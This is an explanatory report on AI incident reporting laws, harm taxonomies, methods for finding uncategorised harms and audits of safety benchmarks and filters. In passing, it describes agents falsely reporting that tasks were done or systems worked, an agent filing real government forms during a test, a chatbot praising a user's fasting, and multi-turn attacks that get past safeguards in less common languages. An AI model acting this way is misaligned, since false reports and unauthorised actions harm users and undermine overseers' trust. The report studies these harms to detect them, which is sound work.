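| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Takes effect in January 2027 |

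The National Law Review reported the EU postponement in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports. They also argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

A reporting threshold can exclude even one of the year's best-known AI security incidents, the breach of Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that according to California officials the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It could therefore be missing from California's mandatory record. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

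GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would cover cases such as one in which an agent filed real government forms during a test. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and make actions easier to trace to a particular agent, since investigators can't classify an incident's cause without that evidence.

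Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where someone uses it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn how people use it, so a law that relies on developers' reports could miss this kind of attack.

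These thresholds fill some of a taxonomy's categories and leave others empty. The user who fainted after a chatbot praised their fasting would not appear in either American record, because one person fainting does not count as a catastrophe. A new law can also create a false trend. Reports may rise after January 2027 only because New York has started to require them, so analysts should mark that date on their charts.

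### A two-tier reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford propose combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. Regulators would review the list regularly and expand it as they learned more.

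The proposal draws on 11 existing reporting systems. For example, manufacturers of medical devices must report certain problems to the FDA, while patients and doctors can report them voluntarily. An American aviation system protects people from some penalties if they report safety problems. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless the companies were wilfully negligent. They also suggest sending reports to existing regulators where possible, so the FDA would handle reports about a faulty medical AI.

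*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends much the same system. Its support is not fully independent, because three of the Stanford authors also worked on it. Both papers acknowledge serious difficulties.

A short list makes reports consistent but can exclude harms that nobody expected, while a long one can give regulators too many trivial reports. The voluntary tier is meant to catch the unexpected harms, but it has all the biases of spontaneous reports. It is likely to miss discrimination, which is often hard for one person to detect. Gailmard and colleagues say that their narrow list doesn't make existing risks such as bias less important, but under their proposal, reporting of those risks would at first depend mostly on volunteers.

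Companies may also ignore mandatory reporting rules. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. Legal protection for companies that report could encourage reporting, but it might also let a company escape the consequences of a preventable harm. Limiting the protection to prompt and complete reports seems a reasonable compromise.

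Cost is another objection. The US cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory incident reports could cost billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits would probably exceed that, though estimates of the cost of cyber incidents vary widely. They also suggest requiring fewer reports from developers who test their models thoroughly before release. This would save money but make the record less complete, since one purpose of reporting is to find harms that such tests miss.

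Finally, Gailmard and colleagues admit that reports cannot show the size of a risk without data on use. AI companies usually have such data in their logs, so a regulator could require each developer to submit quarterly counts of users and conversations, broken down by product and type of use. Developers might object that these figures are commercially sensitive, but the regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only rates.

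### What report counts should decide

Reports are good evidence that a harm exists, so a single well-documented case can justify adding a category, but a lack of reports is not enough reason to remove one.

The ten reports suggested earlier as the threshold for a new category could represent about 167 cases if 94% go unreported, or 1,000 if 99% do. A company should therefore also accept other evidence, such as a survey, a red-team finding or a pattern in its own logs. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or widespread to measure through individual reports.

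Report counts are an even worse guide to how much data each category needs. Suppose a chatbot threatens 1,000 users in a year and gives biased career advice to 10,000 others. Threats are shocking, so 20% of the threatened users complain. Biased advice is hard to recognise without seeing what other people were told, so only 1% of the users who received it complain. If the company divides 3,000 new training examples in proportion to complaints, threats get 2,000 and biased advice gets 1,000, although biased advice affected ten times as many users.

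| Basis for the division | Threats | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints (200 and 100) | 2,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
| People affected (1,000 and 10,000) | 273 examples | 2,727 examples |
| Equal shares | 1,500 examples | 1,500 examples |

Dividing the examples in proportion to complaints would give biased advice half as many as threats, even though biased advice is more common. The filter would probably get better at catching threats and remain poor at catching biased advice. If the company also counted what its filter flagged, biased advice would look even rarer, and the next round of data could be more uneven.

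It is better to give every category a fixed minimum number of examples, then add more where the harm is severe or the filter makes many mistakes. Dividing examples by the number of people affected could also leave too few for rare harms that are more severe or harder for a filter to learn. Complaints can still help the company choose realistic examples within each category. The company should record why each category received its share, so that a later reviewer can tell whether a category has few examples because of a judgement about the harm or only because few people complained.

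## Finding harms that have no category

Dividing training examples fairly among categories only helps with harms that are already on the list. Reports of a new harm usually end up under an old label, so someone has to look for them there.

### How a fixed list hides a new harm

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to submit an application for housing benefit. The agent replies that it has done so, but it never pressed "submit", and the user misses the deadline. The user's complaint goes to a labeller who has the twelve MLCommons categories, none of which fits, and no "other". The labeller could choose specialised advice because the matter is financial, nonviolent crimes because the agent lied, or "safe" because the text contains nothing dangerous.

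When a harm fits no category, labellers have understandable reasons to pick an existing one anyway. The form requires an answer, the list looks complete, and a supervisor may compare their choices with other people's. Even where "other" is an option, choosing it often requires a written explanation. Once a labeller picks an existing category, the record looks like any other in it.

Some evidence usually remains, though each kind also has a more ordinary explanation.

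| Evidence | What to look for | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual entries | Similar descriptions under "other" | Labellers overlooked an existing category |
| Low confidence | A group of similar records that labellers or a model found hard to classify | The records are short or vague |
| Disagreement | Similar records in many different categories | The definitions are unclear |
| Text that doesn't match its label | Complaints under "nonviolent crimes" that mention no criminal | A labeller was careless |

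When a taxonomy has no category for a harm, labellers tend to scatter similar records across several categories, whereas an unclear definition mostly divides labellers between two. If 60 users complain about agents that falsely reported success, labellers might put 22 of the complaints under specialised advice, 15 under nonviolent crimes, 8 under privacy and 15 under "safe", so no single category grows enough for anyone to notice.

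Low confidence is probably the least dependable clue that a harm has no category. A model that has learned to treat every money problem as specialised advice may misclassify the housing complaint with high confidence. To find such cases, someone who hasn't seen the labels can describe each record in a sentence, and a colleague can compare the descriptions with the category definitions.

### What annotators wrote under "other"

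NVIDIA looked for new harm categories as part of its labelling. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations that 12 annotators sorted into 12 harm categories or "other". Annotators who chose "other" either picked from a list of further categories or described the harm in their own words.

The NVIDIA team later standardised these answers into nine new categories: illegal activity, immoral or unethical content, unauthorised advice, political misinformation and conspiracy, fraud and deception, copyright and plagiarism, high-risk government decisions, malware, and manipulation. The team calls these categories sparse, but naming them in a filter's instructions still helped. The team trained two filters on the same examples with the same safe and unsafe labels, and the one whose instructions named the nine extra categories was better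 at telling safe content from unsafe.

The exercise is weaker evidence that "other" reveals harms new to the whole field. Annotators could see examples of possible "other" categories, so some of the ideas came from the team. Several of the nine, such as copyright and unauthorised advice, resemble categories that MLCommons already had. The prompts also came from existing collections, some of which researchers had written to test for known dangers, and annotators can't discover a harm that none of the prompts involves.

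Annotators could also choose "needs caution" when they were unsure. The team counted these cases as safe when training its filters, to make the filters more permissive. This suits a gaming chatbot, one of the team's examples, but it makes new harms harder to find. If an annotator hesitates because a harm is unfamiliar, the filter learns to treat that harm as safe. It would be safer to keep uncertain examples out of the training data until someone has reviewed them.

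### Clustering whole drug reports

Drug safety has a similar problem with syndromes that nobody has named. One doctor may report headache and fatigue, another dizziness and fainting, and a third may offer a diagnosis. An analyst who counts one term at a time would not connect these reports. Grouping terms by meaning, as Dupuch and colleagues did, would not help much either, because "headache" and "fatigue" mean different things. They are connected because the same patients have both.

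Cluster analysis looks for such connections by grouping whole reports that contain similar combinations of terms. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization, applied it to reports on vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cervical cancer. In 2013, Japan raised a concern about a chronic pain syndrome, Denmark about POTS, a condition in which the heart races when a person stands up, and the Netherlands about long-lasting fatigue. In *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (2016), Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues suspected that reporters were using different terms for similar conditions.

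They took 39,953 reports, each with at least two terms, from the World Health Organization's database. A program first put the reports into groups at random and calculated how common each term was in each group. It then moved every report to a group that matched it better, recalculated, and repeated. Because the result depends on the random start, the researchers ran the program 100 times and kept reports together only if they had shared a group in at least 90 runs. Norén, Meldau and Chandler (2021) later described a version of this method under the name vigiGroup.

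The program found 54 clusters of five or more reports. The four largest held 71% of all reports and described known reactions, such as a sore arm, a fever or fainting just after the injection. Four smaller clusters, with 694 reports in total, mostly combined headache and dizziness with fatigue or fainting. The share of serious reports in these four clusters ranged from 44% to 89%, compared with 24% of HPV vaccine reports overall. Only 15% of the 694 reports listed POTS, the pain syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome, so a search for those diagnoses would have missed most of the reports.

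The researchers then compared HPV vaccines with other vaccines given to females aged 9 to 25. The combination appeared in 596 of 45,780 reports on HPV vaccines and 175 of 32,839 reports on the others, a proportional reporting ratio of 2.44. Without reports from Japan and Denmark, the ratio was 2.28.

None of this established that the vaccine caused the symptoms, or even that the patients had the same illness. Chandler and colleagues call the causal link uncertain. The European Medicines Agency had concluded in 2015 that the evidence did not support a link with POTS or the pain syndrome. The symptoms are also common at that age. In a Danish survey, 30% of 13-year-old girls had headaches every week and 20% felt dizzy.

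Publicity can produce a cluster too. Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports*, grouped 963 serious Danish reports on HPV vaccines into four clusters. One had 130 reports, 95% of which arrived after the start of 2015. A critical television documentary came out that March, and 45 of the reports came in a sudden surge in December. Ward and colleagues think media coverage probably prompted much of this cluster, although new diagnostic criteria for chronic fatigue syndrome may have contributed. They found little support for a new syndrome and cite a nationwide Norwegian study that found no association between the vaccine and chronic fatigue syndrome. A recent review, *A Pocket Manual for Human Papillomavirus Vaccines*, describes the vaccines' safety record as excellent after more than 270 million doses.

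A cluster therefore shows that people are reporting similar things, but an analyst still has to find out why. Publicity may be an especially common reason with complaints about AI, because a viral post can give thousands of users the same words for their experience. Chandler and colleagues left out reports from after the start of 2015 to avoid this effect, but Danish newspapers had already run critical series in 2013. An AI company could check whether a cluster began before the publicity and whether it also appears in countries where few people saw the coverage.

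Clustering can also miss rare harms. The Danish analysis could use only 192 of the 1,144 different terms in its reports, and its authors warn that it may have overlooked small clusters of rare terms. Reading individual reports closely may work better for rare harms. *Safety Monitoring of COVID 19 Vaccines* (2022) describes how European regulators quickly identified a syndrome of blood clots with low platelet counts, although it was new to medicine and had no case definition or known background rate.

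An AI company can test a clustering method on a harm it already knows. It could take 100 old complaints about self-harm, remove their labels, mix them with 5,000 other complaints and see whether the method groups most of the 100 together. Then it could repeat the test with only ten self-harm complaints.

### A taxonomy from 5.7 million Reddit posts

Reddit posts don't come already sorted into harm categories. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, started with 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in the 1,000 forums where AI harms made up the largest share of discussion. They used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to select about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or distress about one, and to write a short summary of each.

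The model then built the taxonomy in three steps:

1. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement". This produced about 1.6 million concepts.
2. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, over several rounds, until 43,000 remained.
3. It received the 20,000 concepts that covered the most posts in a single prompt and arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, each with a definition.

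Finally, the model went back to the full posts and assigned each one to every category it rated at least 70% certain to apply. All the computing, including an earlier run on 12 months of data, cost about $3,500, so a company could afford to repeat the process regularly.

Two researchers checked samples of the model's work.

| Task | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting posts about AI harm | 50 posts the model had accepted and 50 it had rejected | Precision 0.70, recall 0.97 |
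| Summarising posts | 100 posts | 93% factually correct, 96% complete |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts with 129 labels | Precision 89.2% |

The recall of 0.97 is probably too high for the full dataset, because rejected posts made up half of the sample but nine-tenths of the dataset. The figures imply that the researchers found one missed harm among the 50 rejected posts in the sample. If 2% of all 5.2 million rejected posts also described a harm, the model missed about 104,000 of them and its recall was nearer 0.8. One miss is too few for a firm estimate, and the true recall could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to almost 1.

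At a precision of 0.70, about 172,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were not about AI harm. The researchers accepted this because they did not want to discard unfamiliar harms and expected later steps to remove the irrelevant posts. Yet only 21,629 posts ended up under "other". Many of the irrelevant posts were probably routine complaints about slow or faulty products, which fit the category "user frustration and dissatisfaction" well enough. That category covers 45% of all the posts, and its largest subcategory is minor annoyances. The dataset is useful for finding kinds of harm, but its totals are a poor measure of how much harm AI causes.

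### What the posts added

The researchers compared their Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. One subdomain, for example, counted as partly covered because the taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but there were too few for the model to give them a category.

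This comparison shows that the method can rediscover most of the harms that experts already list. It can't confirm the new categories, since the MIT taxonomy has nothing to compare them with. The main additions were:

- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion or changes its personality (8,477 posts)
- unfair pay and penalties that algorithms impose on delivery drivers and other gig workers (34,023 posts)
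- the use of people's writing, images or emails to train AI without their consent (8,091 posts)
- extra work for employees whose managers introduce AI tools before the tools are ready, which the researchers found mainly under misleading claims about AI (12,017 posts)

The Reddit taxonomy also splits privacy into leaks of personal data, leaks of business secrets, training without consent, and surveillance. This is helpful because each needs a different remedy. A company can fix a leak between two users' sessions with better isolation, but that doesn't help a user whose opt-out setting resets after every update.

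Posts about grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Smaller rises followed changes at Character.AI, a companion service. Rowe and colleagues say the effects of such changes were visible in their data within days, but they built the taxonomy from data that ran to June 2026, long after the first surge. A fairer test of early detection would give the model only the posts up to August 2025 and see whether it proposed the category. Grief over changed companions also predates the dataset, since Replika's users described it in 2023.

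### How far to trust the Reddit taxonomy

Reddit users are more likely than the general population to be young, male, American and highly educated. More than half of the posts about companion grief came from three forums. The dataset leaves out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. Over 70% of its posts describe harm to the author.

The third step can lose rare harms, because the model designed the categories without the 23,000 merged concepts, out of 43,000, that covered the fewest posts. This is a serious weakness in a search for new harms, which are often rare at first. The researchers could reduce it by reading a random sample of the discarded concepts, or by checking each month for discarded concepts that are growing quickly. The 21,629 posts under "other" are also worth searching again, since they outnumber the posts on either cybersecurity or intellectual property.

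Because the method breaks posts into separate concepts, it also loses information about which concepts occur together, a problem the Uppsala method avoids. In the housing benefit case, "agent reports success", "task not completed" and "missed deadline" might go to three different parts of the taxonomy, even though their combination makes the harm distinctive.

A language model also chose the names and boundaries of the categories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy, but its training data presumably included many, which may bias it toward familiar divisions. The names it chooses can affect who seems to be at fault, since a post about missing a discontinued companion could fit under "grief" or "addiction". Rowe and colleagues recommend comparing the taxonomies that different models and prompts produce from the same posts. A category that appears in nearly every run would be more credible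 than one that appears once.

### What other sources can reveal

A company can also search users' conversations with its chatbot. *Clio* (2024) presents a system that looks for patterns in millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude while protecting users' privacy. The system found groups of accounts coordinating to generate spam. The spammers had no reason to complain, and a single conversation might have looked like ordinary marketing. The system's developers also use it to look for unexpected problems when they release new capabilities or before major elections.

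Rowe and colleagues point out that conversation logs miss harm to people who never used the product, as well as worries about what a company does with data. For example, a log might contain a request to edit a photo but not the distress of the person in it. Outside researchers usually can't search the logs.

Red teams can find a harm before the public encounters it, and they are well suited to detecting dangerous abilities that ordinary users would never try to use. But their tests are usually short, so they can miss harms that develop over long use, such as the grief an attached user may feel after an AI companion's personality changes.

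Experts can foresee harms that are too slow or widespread for individuals to trace to a product, such as the three MIT subjects missing from the Reddit taxonomy. But they can also overlook problems that would be obvious to other people. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early article from the AI Incident Database, describes a passport photo checker that reported Asian people's eyes as closed. It argues that more diverse teams could have prevented many such incidents, but acknowledges that no team would foresee everything. Both claims are plausible, though the article doesn't test them.

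| Source | Likely to reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" labels | Gaps in one team's list | Harms absent from the dataset |
| Clusters of complaints | Harms that people describe under several names | Rare harms, and harms that nobody reports |
| Social media | Everyday harms, including those to people who don't use the product | Harms to people who don't post, and slow changes in society |
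| Conversation logs | Coordinated misuse and changes in how people use a product | What happens after the conversation |
| Red teaming | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | Effects of months of use |
| Expert foresight | Large-scale and future harms | Experiences unfamiliar to the experts |

Evidence of a possible new harm is more convincing when it comes from two sources with different weaknesses. If forum posts describe grief over losing an AI companion, for instance, a company could check whether users also mention this grief in cancellation forms before deciding whether to add a category for it. Finding it there would add much more than ten more posts from the same forum.

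### Harms that no user would notice

Some harms go unreported because the victims don't know about them. One Reddit user described a coding tool that showed them internal web addresses and passwords for online services from another person's project. The project's owner may never have learned of the leak. Another user's agent kept saying that a system was "connected" and "working", and the user learned that this was false only by testing the system. People who trusted a similar message without testing it would not have known there was a problem to post about.

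Companies can look for these harms directly, but each kind needs its own check:

| Harm | Why the user may not notice | A way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent falsely reports success | The message looks normal | Compare the agent's messages with the record of its actions |
| Biased career advice | Users see only their own answers | Send the same question with different names and compare the answers |
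| A leak to another user | The other user sees it | Plant fake secrets in test accounts and search other accounts' answers for them |
| Gradual loss of a skill | The change is slow | Test the same people over several months, with and without the AI |

Someone must suspect a harm before they can design a check for it. To find harms that nobody suspects, the company can ask people with varied backgrounds to read a random sample of conversations and agent records every month. Before they see the taxonomy, the readers should describe in their own words anything that seems wrong, so that the existing categories don't influence them. If they read 200 records, they have an 87% chance of coming across a problem that affects one record in 100, but only an 18% chance for a problem that affects one in 1,000, provided that the problem is visible in the record.

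## Auditing datasets and filters for gaps

An audit shows how much a taxonomy, dataset or filter is missing overall by comparing it with an outside reference. Reading random records can't show this, though it can turn up a harm that nobody suspected. Coverage is the share of the reference's harms that the taxonomy names, the dataset contains or the filter detects. Users therefore learn very little from a company's claim to cover 95% of harms unless the company names the reference.

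### How the reference changes the result

The reference can be another taxonomy, a law, a set of reports or a map of how people use the product. Suppose the company behind a companion app has examples for every category on its own list.

| Reference | What the auditor finds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own list | Examples for 12 of 12 categories | 100% |
| Another taxonomy | Examples for 15 of 24 categories | 63% |
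| A law | Examples for 6 of 8 banned practices | 75% |
| Recent complaints | 310 of 500 concern a harm with examples | 62% |
| A random sample of use | 450 of 1,000 conversations are in a language and format that the dataset contains | 45% |

All five figures are correct, so the company could publish whichever it liked best.

Published audits differ in the same way. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. However, the six benchmarks were mostly general tests, and a single exam-style benchmark supplied 59% of the questions. *Taxonomy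 and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists six benchmarks devoted to autonomy and control, including one with 86 tasks on self-replication, so the gap found in *Bench-2-CoP* does not extend to the whole field.

Even a serious safety test can fall outside every category in an audit's reference. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed a Swahili test of whether agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) uses a reference with six categories, such as hate speech and self-harm, and the Kenyan test fits none of them. Someone who heard only that an institute had tested AI safety in Swahili might wrongly assume that it had tested for self-harm.

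Taxonomies derived from regulation or theory can miss failures in real products, a concern Kong (2026) describes in *Child Safety in Generative AI*. Reports show such failures but over-represent harms that people notice and talk about. An auditor should therefore use at least two references with different weaknesses and publish both results. The references also need to be short enough to use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) argues that the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists many hundreds of risks, is too large for deciding what an audit should include. The repository's 24 subdomains are more practical.

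### What reviews of benchmarks and datasets found

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks that the developers defined in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels they use.

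Benchmarks need fixed questions to compare models, so the 81% is less of a concern than it sounds. It becomes a problem when people treat a good score as evidence about risks the benchmark doesn't test. Only 34% of the benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) reviews 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 are entirely in English, and very few contain natural conversations between users and AI systems. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their examples from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. The review is now two years old, so these shares may have changed.

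Benchmarks for agents cover most kinds of risk, but the tests are narrow. Li, Fung and colleagues checked 40 benchmarks against ten risk categories. Nine categories are each the main subject of at least three benchmarks, but no benchmark focuses mainly on robustness, a category that includes acting on invented information. Seven benchmarks concern an agent's memory, but none tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarises a long session to save space. Thirty-four of the benchmarks use simple sandboxes, and only five use more realistic containers or live systems.

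The researchers also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Doing well on one benchmark did not make a model more likely to do well on the others. The first author assigned the risk categories alone, using language models to check for errors, so a second person might count the coverage somewhat differently.

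### An audit in five steps

**1. The auditor builds a crosswalk** that maps each label in the dataset to the reference. Onuoha and colleagues kept every dataset's original labels and recorded each mapping, so that a reader who disagreed could redo it. They mapped each label by its written definition instead of its name. If a label spanned two categories, they recorded both, and if it fitted none, they marked it as outside the reference.

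**2. The auditor counts the examples** in the dataset itself by category, language, format and severity. Published totals can be wrong. One paper that Onuoha and colleagues checked describes 986 prompts in Hausa, a major West African language, but the public release contained 300. Totals across datasets can also count the same text twice. A Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled items combines three older collections, two of which were already in the audit under their own names.

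The table shows what the researchers found in 25 language portions of 21 resources. "Native" means that people wrote the text in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translations | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
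| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted translations | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

French has no native data on misinformation, but Swahili does because researchers collected tweets about a Kenyan election, so the gaps don't simply follow the amount of text in each language. The lack of native data on self-harm in both African languages is more worrying, because people often mention suicide indirectly and a translation from English won't contain the local expressions.

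Conversation format matters too. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which newer chatbots mostly resisted single harmful requests translated into less common languages, but gave harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time when the attacker spread the request over several messages. The only Hausa and Swahili dialogue data in the audit was synthetic and machine-translated.

**3. The auditor measures detection in each cell.** A cell is one combination of categories, such as severe self-harm in Swahili conversations. The auditor runs the filter on the cell's harmful examples and reports recall with a 95% confidence interval. If the filter catches 18 of 20, recall is 90%, but the interval runs from 70% to 97%. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

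A model with a perfect benchmark result may still give harmful answers to some prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 independent prompts to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. The same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts for a rate of one in 1,000, and about three million for one in a million. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to check for common harms, but not for very rare catastrophic ones.

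For rare harms, a test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones is more useful than a longer test. In Kaur's illustration, a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the red team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide the same evidence if the unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model to one in 2,000. These rates are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own rates by testing models known to be safe or unsafe.

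The number of cells grows quickly. Twelve categories, three languages, two formats and three levels of severity make 216 cells, and 300 examples in each would total 64,800. Most companies will have to fill the severe cells first and combine some of the others. With a 95% confidence interval for each of the 216 cells, about 11 intervals would miss the true value by chance, so it makes sense to retest a cell where the filter scored poorly before retraining the filter.

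**4. Check fresh reports.** The auditor takes a random sample of reports that arrived after the last revision, because the editors may have written the categories to fit older ones. Two people then independently mark whether each report fits a category fully, partly or not at all. Rowe and colleagues used a similar scale to compare their Reddit taxonomy with MIT's.

**5. Ranking the gaps.** A gap's rank should depend on both how many harmful messages the filter misses and how much damage each could do. In this invented example, the weights show how much worse the company considers one case than another.

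| Gap | Cases a year | Share missed | Cases missed | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to keep chatting, in English | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Encouragement of self-harm, in Hausa | 200 | 70% | 140 | 100 | 14,000 |
| Agent submits a form without permission | 50 | 90% | 45 | 20 | 900 |

If the company ranked the gaps by frequency alone, it would fix the English gap first. The weights are a judgement, so the company should check whether other reasonable values change the order. Here self-harm stays at the top unless its weight falls below about 14. The company should count cases from logs or surveys where possible, because complaints would distort the count. Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in estimated risk once the estimate includes how often the harmful situation occurs in real use.

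### Filter scores by category

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, show that a filter's average score can hide large gaps. They collected more than 150 policies from eight areas, including social media, finance and education, and used language models to write over 100,000 examples. Each harmful example has a safe counterpart on the same topic. The table gives the recall of four of the 19 filters they tested.

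| Filter | Messaging and posting platforms | EU AI Act | Finance | Computer code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 55% | 4% | 61% | 29% | 76% |
| WildGuard (Ai2) | 85% | 73% | 77% | 50% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 79% | 86% | 55% | 90% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Some of the low figures are probably due to gaps in a taxonomy rather than faults in a filter. The AI Act bans practices such as subliminal manipulation, for which Llama Guard 4 has no category. The policies also came mostly from Western institutions and global platforms, so the scores may not apply elsewhere.

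Scores also vary widely within one policy. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Newer filters had wider coverage but did not improve in every category. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, the average score on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech, however, fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

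An auditor needs to test each language separately, because filters and models don't always do worst in less common languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, all the families of filters scored highest on the English version. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports 22 model configurations that were easier to attack in English than in languages with little training data. The first study measures detection by filters and the second measures how well chatbots resist attacks, so both results can be correct.

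Bad translation can also distort an audit's results. Onuoha and colleagues report that UbuntuGuard's Hausa policies scored 66 for translation quality, below the benchmark's own threshold of 70, while the Swahili ones scored 93. A filter that fails on the Hausa version may have received a garbled rule.

### Estimating what the reports have not shown

An audit can only count gaps that appear in its references, but statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya and found 118 species only once and 74 twice. The large number of species found only once suggested that many others had not been caught.

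Suppose a company sorts 2,000 reports into 180 themes. Sixty of the themes have one report each, and 20 have two. The Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, gives the share of further reports that would fall on themes the company has not seen:

unseen share ≈ reports that are the only one on their theme / all reports = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

This is because, if we compare any one report with the other 1,999, its theme is new only if none of them shares it. That is true of 60 of the 2,000 reports.

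Chao's estimate, from 1984, gives a minimum for the total number of themes:

total themes ≥ themes seen + (themes seen once)² / (2 × themes seen twice) = 180 + 60² / (2 × 20) = 270

At least 90 themes are therefore missing. The two results are consistent because the missing themes are rare. If 90 missing themes together account for 3% of further reports, each accounts for about one report in 3,000 on average.

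A common approximation gives the 3% estimate a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee that holds no matter how common the themes are. For 2,000 reports, it only rules out an unseen share above about 14%.

Both estimates assume that the reports are independent, that they come from an unchanging mix of themes, and that the company sorts them consistently. Small errors can make a large difference:

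- Duplicates make the sample look more complete. If 20 of the 60 single reports entered the database twice, 40 themes would appear once and 40 twice. The unseen share would fall to 2% and Chao's minimum to 200.
- Splitting one theme into several has the opposite effect. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrases left as separate items inflate the estimate. If 20 of the single reports were only rewordings of common complaints, the correct figures would be 160 themes seen, an unseen share of 2% and a minimum of 200.
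- Very broad themes can hide the problem. If the company sorted all 2,000 reports into 12 large categories, none would have a single report and the unseen share would be zero.

Neither estimate can predict harms that do not yet exist. If a chatbot only writes text, no number of complaints about it will include a case of an agent submitting forms. Once the product can submit forms, the mix of possible reports changes and the old estimates no longer apply. Both estimates also cover only further reports, so they leave out harms that nobody reports.

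A few reports on a theme may not be enough to train a filter. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing method to situations that appear in the data too rarely for a model to handle reliably. An auditor could likewise set a minimum, such as 20 examples per theme, and estimate how much use involves themes with fewer.

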